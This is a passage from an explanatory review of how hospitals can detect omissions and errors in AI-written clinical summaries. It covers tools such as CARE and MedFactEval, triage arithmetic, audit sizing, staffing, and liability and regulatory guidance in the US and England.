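Someone who knows what mattered in a case can make omissions quicker to find by listing what the summary must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, senior physicians at Stanford read the original discharge summaries of 30 patients and named three key facts for each. One such fact was that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. For each fact, ten language models then voted on whether an AI-written summary included it, and the majority decided.

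The researchers tested this "jury" on 60 summaries, two for each patient. A version of their MedAgentBrief tool running on GPT-4o wrote half of them, and a version running on DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rest. Seven physicians judged whether each key fact was present, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. On the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's agreement with the panel had a Cohen's kappa of 81%, compared with an average of 67% for a single physician.

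This result shows that the jury is about as good as one physician, but not that it is better, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −1 to 29 percentage points. On the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, the jury's kappa was 75%, two points above a single physician's. The comparison also slightly favours the jury, because the researchers compared it with the majority of all seven physicians but compared each physician with the majority of the other six, which is a less stable standard.

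According to the jury, summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained only 48% of the key facts. The share was 65% when MedAgentBrief was used to draft and revise the summaries in several steps.

However, the jury cannot find a missing fact that nobody named. In the earlier worked example, a physician might name the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the follow-up X-ray. The faulty summary would score three out of three, even though it leaves out that the team stopped metformin. The physicians in the study also chose their facts from an existing discharge summary, so they were unlikely to name anything its author had forgotten.

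The researchers plan to have clinicians name key facts for their own patients and get immediate feedback on each draft. But a clinician who can name a fact may well notice if the draft omits it, so the method is probably more useful for comparing summarisers than for reminding clinicians of facts they forgot.

### How CARE decides what to flag

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks every sentence in the source, so nobody has to list the facts in advance. GPT-5-mini rates whether each sentence belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it, scoring 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. The model does each rating five times, and CARE averages the scores.

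Let *i* be the sentence's importance score and *m* its missing score, which is 1 minus the coverage score. CARE flags the sentence as a possible omission if

*i* ≥ τ and *m* ≥ γ

where τ (tau) and γ (gamma) are thresholds between 0 and 1. For one set of hospital records, the researchers arrived at τ = 0.30 and γ = 0.05. Suppose the model rates a sentence about stopping metformin as essential four times and as merely relevant once, and finds no trace of it in the summary. Then *i* is 0.9, *m* is 1, and CARE flags the sentence.

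Lower thresholds catch more omissions but produce more flags. CARE sets its thresholds using conformal calibration, a family of methods that choose thresholds from labelled examples and give a statistical guarantee that holds even if the scores are poor. For omissions, it uses Learn-Then-Test, which is closely related to standard conformal methods.

The researchers start with *n* example documents. GPT-5, a stronger model, labels the source sentences, using a human-written summary as a guide. A sentence counts as a true omission if it is important and the AI summary doesn't cover it. For each document, the loss *L* is the share of true omissions that CARE fails to flag, or 0 if the document has no true omissions. *R* is the average loss over all documents of the same kind, including future ones. The researchers aim to keep *R* at or below a target, α, which they set at 0.15.

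Nobody can observe *R* directly, so CARE tests 441 pairs of thresholds on the examples, in a fixed order that starts with the loosest. For each pair, it calculates a *p*-value, which limits how likely such a low loss would be if *R* were really above α. If the *p*-value is no higher than δ (delta), set at 0.05, the pair passes and CARE tests the next one. It stops at the first failure, then uses whichever passing pair produces the fewest flags. This gives the guarantee

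Pr(*R* ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where Pr means probability. In other words, there is at least a 95% chance that calibration will produce thresholds that miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. The fixed order matters because a bad pair can pass only if the first bad pair in the sequence passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing all 441 pairs separately would give bad pairs many more chances to get lucky.

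More examples allow stricter thresholds. If CARE misses nothing in *n* examples, the *p*-value is (1 − α)^*n*, or 0.85^*n*, which falls below 0.05 only when *n* is at least 19. With fewer examples, CARE flags the entire source. By the researchers' formula, a pair of thresholds can pass only if its loss on the examples is at most about 4% with 50 examples, or about 11% with 350.

### What the guarantee assumes

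The guarantee holds only if the examples and future documents come from the same population. A hospital that introduces a new note template or starts using CARE in another department should therefore calibrate it again. The thresholds were still fairly robust. When Bedi and colleagues moved them between five kinds of document without recalibrating, the average loss exceeded 15% in only one of 20 combinations, where it was 15.5%.

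The guarantee also holds only on average across documents, so many individual documents can still have unflagged omissions. The table shows results for three kinds of source with a 15% target.

| Source | Average sentences | Sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Documents with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation transcripts | 52 | 15 (29%) | 5.7% | 12% |
| Public hospital records | 115 | 71 (62%) | 10.4% | 63% |
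| Full sets of hospital notes | 359 | 236 (66%) | 9.1% | 94% |

All omissions count equally, so the one that CARE misses in a long record could be the most dangerous. The researchers didn't weight omissions by severity because they had no clinically validated severity ratings to use.

CARE's guarantee depends on what GPT-5 labels as an omission. On 15 consultation transcripts that two clinicians also labelled, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions one clinician labelled and 21.0% of those the other labelled. A hospital could calibrate CARE on its own clinicians' labels instead, but even at 8.4 seconds per sentence, labelling 50 full sets of hospital notes would take one clinician about 42 hours.

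### What the reviewer sees

CARE leaves the summary's text unchanged. It highlights source text that the summary may have left out in blue and, using a separate threshold, highlights possible hallucinations in the summary in red.

In one example, a man with heart failure saw his doctor after a visit to the emergency department. CARE flagged six of the 38 turns in their conversation. According to GPT-5's labels, two of the six contained information missing from the summary: that he had no vision problems after cataract surgery, and that the doctor thought he was doing well after that operation and the removal of a skin cancer. The summary already covered the other four. Reading six turns instead of 38 saves time, though neither omission seems likely to change his treatment.

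The saving is much smaller for hospital notes, because CARE flags about two-thirds of the sentences. In the earlier time model, omission flags cut the check from 33 minutes to 17 because the reviewer could skip four-fifths of the reading. If the reviewer had to read 66% of the record, the check would take about 26 minutes.

### Three clinicians try the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether the flags help reviewers. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some from consultations and some from hospital stays. The researchers randomly assigned 37 of the 75 reviews to show CARE's flags and 38 to show none. The clinicians highlighted important information that was missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

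| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Time per source sentence | 8.40 seconds | 7.95 seconds |
| Time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% is the study's main result, but an omission counted as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.08). GPT-5 assessed 70 of the edited summaries and found that editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without flags. The flags may have alerted clinicians to more omissions, but there is no sign that they led to more complete summaries.

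The flags didn't noticeably save time either. The clinicians seem to have read most of the source anyway, which may be why they found 22% of the omissions without help from a flag. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the flags.

The study was too small to show how other clinicians would respond. It had three reviewers, all co-authors of the paper. Without flags, two of them found 70% and 63% of omissions, while the third found 20%. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE, so the current version might do better or worse.

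### The burden of false flags

CARE showed about 25 flags per review, and GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of them, or four to five per review, as true omissions. Dismissing the 20 or so false flags would take nearly two minutes at five seconds each. A reviewer who has to dismiss four flags out of five may also start to skim them.

Clinicians' own highlights were no more precise. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, of which 15.2% were true omissions according to the same labels. This low figure probably reflects the labels more than the clinicians' judgment, since GPT-5 determined importance from a single human-written summary. When clinicians could see CARE's flags, they highlighted 52% of the flagged sentences themselves. The flags may have influenced them, but they evidently thought many of the "false" ones were worth including.

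Another option is to show the reviewer only the most likely omissions. *OmitEHR* learns what matters from 5,000 past hospital stays by comparing the notes with the summaries clinicians wrote. It ranks the sentences in a new record by importance, uses a language model to check whether the AI summary covers the top 100, and flags any that are missing. Screening one summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

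Its top ten flags for each summary made up half of the 500 possible omissions that two clinicians judged in the review described earlier. At least one clinician accepted 56.4% of these flags, and both accepted 28.4%. The other half came from a system that, much like CARE, asked a language model to judge importance. For those flags, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. Past summaries seem to be a better guide to what clinicians consider important than a model's own judgement, but a tool trained on them may learn to ignore information that clinicians habitually leave out.

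Ten flags are much easier to review than 25, or the 236 that CARE averages on full sets of hospital notes. But a top-ten list doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of omissions missed. CARE does limit that share, and lets the number of flags grow.

### What AI scribes most often leave out

Clinicians could also find omissions faster without any software, by looking first for the kinds of information that AI tools tend to drop. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight consultations performed by actors to seven commercial scribes. They compared the scribes' notes with the transcripts, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

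Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Only 5.3% of omissions had an average severity of 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the severe errors. Longer notes did not have significantly fewer errors, so a clinician can't assume that a detailed note is complete.

The scribes most often left out psychosocial details (such as stress at work or a fear of cancer), normal findings, and symptoms the patient reported. Draper and colleagues suggest that clinicians check these first. This is practical for a visit note because the clinician has just heard the conversation and can quickly recall what the patient was worried about.

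It is less clear whether checking only these three categories would catch the most harmful omissions, because the researchers chose the categories by how often scribes drop them. If 60% of serious omissions fall into these categories and a clinician finds 70% of the omissions there, the clinician would catch 42% of all serious omissions, compared with the one-third of flawed drafts that physicians caught in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. If only 40% fall into these categories, the clinician would catch 28% and might do better to review the whole note.

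Medication is the most obvious omission from the list. The paper recommends in its abstract that clinicians check for missing medications, but doesn't include this in its practical recommendations. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found that the largest group of errors was missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication.

The list is also less suitable for hospital summaries. Patients can report dozens of symptoms during a long stay, so looking for all of them would save little time. The list doesn't cover the late events and test results that were often missing in the Stanford pilot. A hospital would be better off with its own list for each type of document, based on the omissions found in its full checks and how much harm they could do. Draper and colleagues didn't test whether focused reviewers find more omissions, so the hospital would need to compare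 detection rates with and without the list.

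## Designing a review process for thousands of summaries

A hospital that produces thousands of summaries a month can't give each one a full check, and no current tool is reliable enough to replace one. It can, however, use triage to direct experts to the summaries likeliest to contain a serious error. The whole process could run in this order:

1. Test the summariser and the automated checker on local records before launch.
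2. Run the checker on every draft before a clinician edits it.
3. Sort the drafts by how likely they are to contain an error and how much harm it could do.
4. Give the flagged drafts a full check and the rest a short review.
5. Correct the text and have the responsible clinician sign it.
6. Audit a random sample of signed summaries, including some that the checker didn't flag.

Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, but none of the studies described so far tested the whole sequence.

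### Testing before launch

A hospital needs to test a summariser on its own patients, because error rates depend on the model, the prompt and the source record. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advise hospitals to ask whether a vendor will validate its tool on a sample representative of the setting where they will use it. The sample should cover many departments. For example, the developers of the PDSQI-9 rating form chose 200 patients from 11 specialties (Lammert, 2025, *CU Researcher Introducing a New Standard for Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization*).

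A Dutch academic hospital ran a suitable comparison in April 2025. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair an LLM had written. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both, but the reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the LLM's. They rejected nine of the LLM's (3.1%). The median scores don't show this difference, so a test should also count unusable summaries.

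Testing can also reveal faults in the set-up that would otherwise affect every summary. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues had 19 clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' in London rate summaries from an app in which cancer patients record their symptoms and medication. Some of the lowest ratings were for apparent dosing errors and outdated information. The model had never received the medication details that the raters expected, and the summaries didn't state which dates they covered. The developers fixed the problems and planned a second test before launch. All the authors work for Careology, which makes the app.

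The automated checker also needs testing. Ahmad and colleagues used a model to score 103 summaries, and some of its completeness scores were very low. When the researchers read those summaries, they found that the model had mostly marked them down because the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence. If the hospital had used these scores for triage, its experts would have spent hours on summaries with nothing wrong.

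The hospital should keep its test cases and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The key-fact method in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* suits this because clinicians name the facts once and a jury of models can then score each new version. A cheaper jury of three models also met the study's standard for being no worse than a single physician.

### From draft to signature

The hospital needs one tool to check the statements in each draft and another to look for omissions, since a tool that does one well may do the other badly. It then has to use both sets of results to rank the drafts for review. The CliniCIRCA judge's ranking of summaries is some evidence that this can work, though it did not cover omissions.

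The full check should cover the whole draft, not just the flagged statements. The checker will have missed some errors in the draft, and a reviewer who starts from its flags may not look for others. If the reviewer is not the treating clinician, the corrected draft has to go back to that clinician for signature, along with any questions the reviewer couldn't resolve from the record.

The two-minute review works best if it concentrates on what software can't detect. A clinician can read a 250-word summary in about a minute. With source links, they can look up six high-risk statements, such as the doses of blood thinners and insulin, in another 30 seconds. That leaves 30 seconds to add anything that has happened since the model wrote the draft. Kahl and colleagues also recommend giving physicians access to the source notes.

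It is unclear how people will behave when these steps are combined. A clinician who knows that the checker has passed a draft may read it less carefully. Bedi and colleagues tested whether flags within a document help clinicians, but they didn't use the flags to decide which documents needed a longer review. To test triage properly, researchers would have to give flagged and unflagged drafts different reviews, then count the errors left in the signed summaries.

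### An illustration with 100 summaries

Suppose a hospital has 100 drafts, and 20 of them contain one serious error each. Checking all 100 in full, at 10 minutes each, takes 16.7 hours. If the reviewers find 80% of the errors, they miss four.

Suppose a checker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines the drafts first. It flags 16 of the 20 flawed drafts and eight of the 80 sound ones, or 24 in total. Reviewers spend four hours fully checking these and find 12.8 of the 16 errors on average. They then spend two minutes on each of the other 76, or about two and a half hours in total, and at a 20% detection rate find 0.8 of the remaining four errors. The process takes about 6.5 hours and misses 6.4 errors, half in flagged drafts and half in unflagged ones.

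In general, the expected number of missed errors is

*E* × [*s*(1 − *d*₁) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*₂)]

where *E* is the number of errors, *s* is the checker's sensitivity, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the detection rates of the full check and the short review.

The table compares this process with some alternatives. The last column repeats the calculation with full checks of 92 minutes, the longest published average.

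| Process | Serious errors missed | Hours, with 10-minute full checks | Hours, with 92-minute full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review of all 100 | 16 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Triage, checker sensitivity 80% | 6.4 | 6.5 | 39.3 |
| Triage, checker sensitivity 50% | 10 | 5.7 | 30.3 |
| Full check of all 100 | 4 | 16.7 | 153.3 |

If the checker's sensitivity falls to 50%, perhaps because it overlooks the same things as the summariser, the process misses 10 errors instead of 6.4. It also takes less time, because the checker sends fewer drafts for a full check, so a manager who tracked only hours would think the process had improved.

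The assumptions probably favor the full check. Ten minutes is about how long physicians took to score a summary, not to check and correct every statement. A detection rate of 80% may also be too high, since the two annotators in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues often found different hallucinations. The calculation also assumes that clinicians find the same share of errors whichever drafts they review. If the errors the checker misses are also hard for people to notice, the short reviews will find fewer than 20% of them.

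### Setting the threshold by harm

To choose a threshold for flagging drafts, a hospital has to decide how much time it is willing to spend to prevent one error. A full check is then worth the extra time if

*p* × (*d*₁ − *d*₂) × *H* > *t*₁ − *t*₂

where *p* is the probability that the draft contains the error, *H* is the time the hospital would spend to catch one such error, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times for a full check and a short review.

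In the illustration, a full check takes eight minutes longer and raises the detection rate by 60 percentage points. If the hospital would spend four hours to catch an error that could seriously harm a patient, it should give a draft a full check when the probability of such an error is above 5.6%. For a minor error that it would spend only 20 minutes to catch, the threshold would be 67%. A possible mistake in the dose of a blood thinner therefore justifies a full check at a much lower probability than a possible mistake in the date of a routine appointment.

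In the illustration, four of the 76 unflagged drafts (5.3%) contain a serious error, just below the 5.6% threshold. Fully checking all 76 would take another 10 hours and catch 2.4 more errors, or about four hours and 13 minutes per error. A hospital willing to spend longer than that to prevent one serious error should give every draft a full check. If full checks took 92 minutes each, catching each extra error would take about 47 hours.

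The hospital needs to convert a checker's score into a probability before using it in the formula. This requires fully checking a sample of past drafts to find out how often drafts with a given score contained a serious error.

Bedi and colleagues' CARE tool uses labelled examples to calibrate its flags for hallucinations as well as omissions. For hallucinations, the hospital limits the probability that a summary contains at least one that is unflagged. With a 15% limit and 100 labelled examples, no more than 14 of the examples can contain an unflagged hallucination. At this setting, CARE flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians had identified in 46 documents.

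The researchers suggest a lower limit where errors are more harmful, as in discharge medication plans, and a higher one where the next reader will still check the source. But CARE flags sentences rather than whole summaries, and it flagged about eight sentences in each summary of a full set of hospital notes. Sending every summary with a flag for a full check would therefore probably select nearly all of them. The hospital would have to sort summaries by the number of flags or by what the flagged sentences are about.

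### How many summaries to audit

An audit can miss a rare error because the sample is too small. If a share *p* of summaries contain the error, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate of about 3/*n* when auditors find no errors. If they find none in 300 summaries, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

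By the same rule, the hospital would have to audit about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of an error that affects one summary in 1,000. At 10 minutes each, that would take 500 hours. The rule assumes that auditors notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 80%, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 audits that find no errors rises to 1.25%.

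The sample has to be random and include unflagged summaries. In the illustration, about 4% of unflagged summaries (3.2 of 76) still contain a serious error after the short review, so a random sample of about 70 would probably include at least one with an error. If the hospital audited only flagged summaries, it would never find these errors, and the checker would seem to have perfect sensitivity.

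Auditors need the unedited draft, the final text and the source record, because no two of them are enough. Comparing the draft with the final text shows what the clinician changed, but not whether the changes were right. Comparing the final text with the source shows which errors remain, but not how many the clinician caught. With all three, auditors can tell what happened to each error:

| In the draft | In the final text | What happened |
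|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The clinician corrected it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The clinician missed it |
| Right | Wrong | The clinician introduced it, or the record changed after the draft |

To make this possible, the hospital must save each draft before anyone edits it. It should also save the checker's flags, the model version and a list of the notes that existed when the model wrote the draft. Without that list, auditors may blame the model for leaving out a test result that arrived hours later.

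Audits on a useful scale are practical. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months. Physicians assessed 356 (4.7%) for errors and rated the possible harm of each error from 0 to 5. The project also used the vendor's figures on how much of the text physicians edited. An audit gives an unbiased error rate only if someone other than the physicians picks the notes, since physicians may choose notes that annoyed them or are quick to check.

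*Beyond Time Saved* suggests another method, in which clinicians write a short version of about one note in 20 before they look at the AI's. Comparing the two versions can reveal omissions that a clinician would overlook after reading a fluent draft. The paper also recommends extra checks of complex conversations, such as those about a serious diagnosis. These checks help find problems, but the hospital should report them separately from the random sample.

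The hospital should not leave monitoring to the vendor. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to audit the documents regularly and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend frequent checks of tools that inform clinical decisions, but only periodic checks of tools that help with documentation. A summariser could easily be classed as a documentation tool. Since the next clinician uses a discharge summary to decide on treatment, it makes more sense to monitor the summariser as a clinical tool. The two organisations also recommend that vendors tell hospitals about model updates, and an update may call for an unplanned check.

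### Who does the work

Under triage, the treating clinicians do the short reviews because they know the patient and will sign the document. Other clinicians can do the full checks, with help from pharmacists on medication and informatics specialists on software faults.

If a hospital produced 1,000 summaries a week with the same error rates as in the illustration, the 240 full checks would take 40 hours, which is one full-time job before allowing for meetings, holidays or questions to the treating team. At 92 minutes per check, the hospital would need more than nine full-time reviewers. The 760 short reviews would take another 25 hours, spread among all the clinicians who sign summaries.

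The short reviews are the part hospitals are most likely to leave out of their staffing plans, because no single clinician spends long on them. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July letter to hospital leaders from NHS England and the UK's device regulator, lists what boards should have in place when they adopt AI scribes. The list includes staff training, incident reporting and attention to automation bias, but not protected time for review.

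Reviewers also need to be available in the evening and at weekends, because patients leave hospital then too. A summary that waits until Monday for a full check may arrive after the patient has seen their GP. The hospital could send the summary on time, marked as provisional, and check the medication section first. It would then have to make sure that any correction reached everyone who had received the first version.

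### When saved minutes become extra patients

The Stanford researchers' warning about higher patient loads matters in England too. NHS England plans to support the use of AI scribes in outpatient clinics first, partly because the time saved can help make room for more appointments and reduce waiting times.

Using the time saved for extra appointments would benefit patients who are waiting for care, but even a small overestimate of that time can lead doctors to check less. Suppose a doctor signs 10 drafts a day, and the hospital expects each one to save two minutes, even after a two-minute review, so it adds a 20-minute appointment. If each draft really saves only one minute, the doctor is 10 minutes short, and the easiest way to recover the time is to spend one minute on each review instead of two.

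The hospital should time the whole review task before changing anyone's schedule. After the change, it should track whether audits find more missed errors as patient numbers rise.

NHS England describes a team at City Health Care Partnership that protected the time it saved with AI scribes for education and training. A hospital could protect time for reviewing drafts in the same way.

### Who is responsible when an error gets through

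The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any resulting harm. Physicians must still review records created with AI. The boards should scrutinise a tool more closely as its functions approach practising medicine.

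Under the policy, a physician who signs a discharge summary with the wrong dose of apixaban is answerable to the state board. This rule is clear and gives physicians a strong reason to read what they sign. But in a triage system, the hospital chose the threshold that left the draft unflagged, and it may have allowed only two minutes for the review.

In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that the policy would make physicians solely liable. According to Law360, he argued that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. The passage on accountability uses the word "ultimately", not "solely". State boards also regulate only physicians, so they could not discipline a software company even if it were mostly at fault. Still, Ehrenfeld's principle fits triage well, since the vendor would be responsible for a known fault in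 the model, the hospital for an unsafe threshold or workload, and the physician for ignoring a clear warning.

Evidence published since 2024 has made the FSMB's position harder to defend. Ashoo argues that the policy made sense when it appeared, but that later studies cast doubt on whether physicians can reliably find the errors they are accountable for. In May 2026, the FSMB announced a workgroup to build on the policy, with a particular focus on AI tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026).

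In England, the hospital is more likely to share the responsibility. NHS England calls liability for AI products "complex and largely uncharted". A hospital trust may owe the patient a duty of care that it can't delegate, so liability can default to the trust if nobody can establish who else was at fault. The trust could still take legal action against the supplier, which is why NHS England advises trusts to set out each side's responsibilities in the contract.

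Device regulators mostly leave it to clinicians to check summaries. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a product is not a medical device if it only drafts discharge summaries for a clinician to review and edit. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its transcripts without review and orders tests by itself.

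The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's examples of non-device software include patient summaries, such as discharge papers, that meet all four criteria. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time, and the FDA notes that urgency also increases automation bias.

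The same reasoning could apply to a clinician with two minutes per summary. Both regulators leave the software outside device regulation because they rely on the clinician's review to make it safe enough, but a review that finds a fifth of the errors provides little of that safety. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that responsibility for inaccurate documents will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar complaint from doctors and patient advocates, who point out that nobody has trained doctors to assess these products.

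American hospitals can now seek a voluntary certificate for their use of AI, which covers governance, monitoring and staff training (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) says the New Jersey hospital group was the first to earn it. The certificate applies to organisations, not products, so it doesn't show that a hospital's summariser is accurate or that its clinicians catch the errors.

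### Should a clinician read every summary?

In the process described here, a clinician still reads every draft. A hospital could instead send out unflagged drafts unread and rely on audits and full checks of the flagged ones.

The arithmetic gives some support to this more selective approach. In the illustration, the short reviews of unflagged drafts take 152 minutes and catch 0.8 errors, or more than three hours per error. In the same time, the hospital could do 15 more full checks, which would catch as many errors if they included one of the four flawed drafts that the checker had missed. Fifteen drafts chosen at random from the 76 would include 0.8 flawed drafts on average, so the checker's ranking would only have to be slightly better than chance.

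Selective review would also be closer to how hospitals treat human-written summaries, which usually go out without a second clinician checking them. In the Imperial College study, reviewers judged the human-written summaries potentially harmful more often than the AI-generated ones. A signature after a hurried review may also cause harm if the next clinician takes it to mean that somebody has verified the contents.

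However, the calculation includes only errors that a checker could in principle find by comparing the summary with the record. The treating clinician may know that the plan changed this morning, that the patient refused a drug, or that the record itself is wrong. Many of the omissions in the Stanford pilot involved events that happened after the overnight draft.

Reading every draft also gives the hospital early warning of repeated errors. If a model update introduced the same mistake into 20 unflagged drafts, and each clinician had only a 20% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one would notice is 99%. A monthly audit might not find the problem for weeks. This works only if clinicians can report errors easily and somebody looks for patterns in the reports.

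Official guidance also favours reading every draft. NHS England expects users to review and approve anything an AI scribe produces before relying on it for patient care, and the FSMB expects physicians to review AI-generated records. The MHRA's exemption for discharge summaries describes drafts that a clinician reviews, so a hospital that skipped the review would need legal advice on whether the exemption still applied.

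The case for having a clinician read every draft is currently stronger for discharge summaries, mainly because that clinician may know things that are not in the record. But a hospital shouldn't rely on a two-minute reading to catch a wrong dose that looks plausible. It should fully check the drafts most likely to contain one, and ask the signing clinician to focus on high-risk medication and on what has changed since the model wrote the draft.
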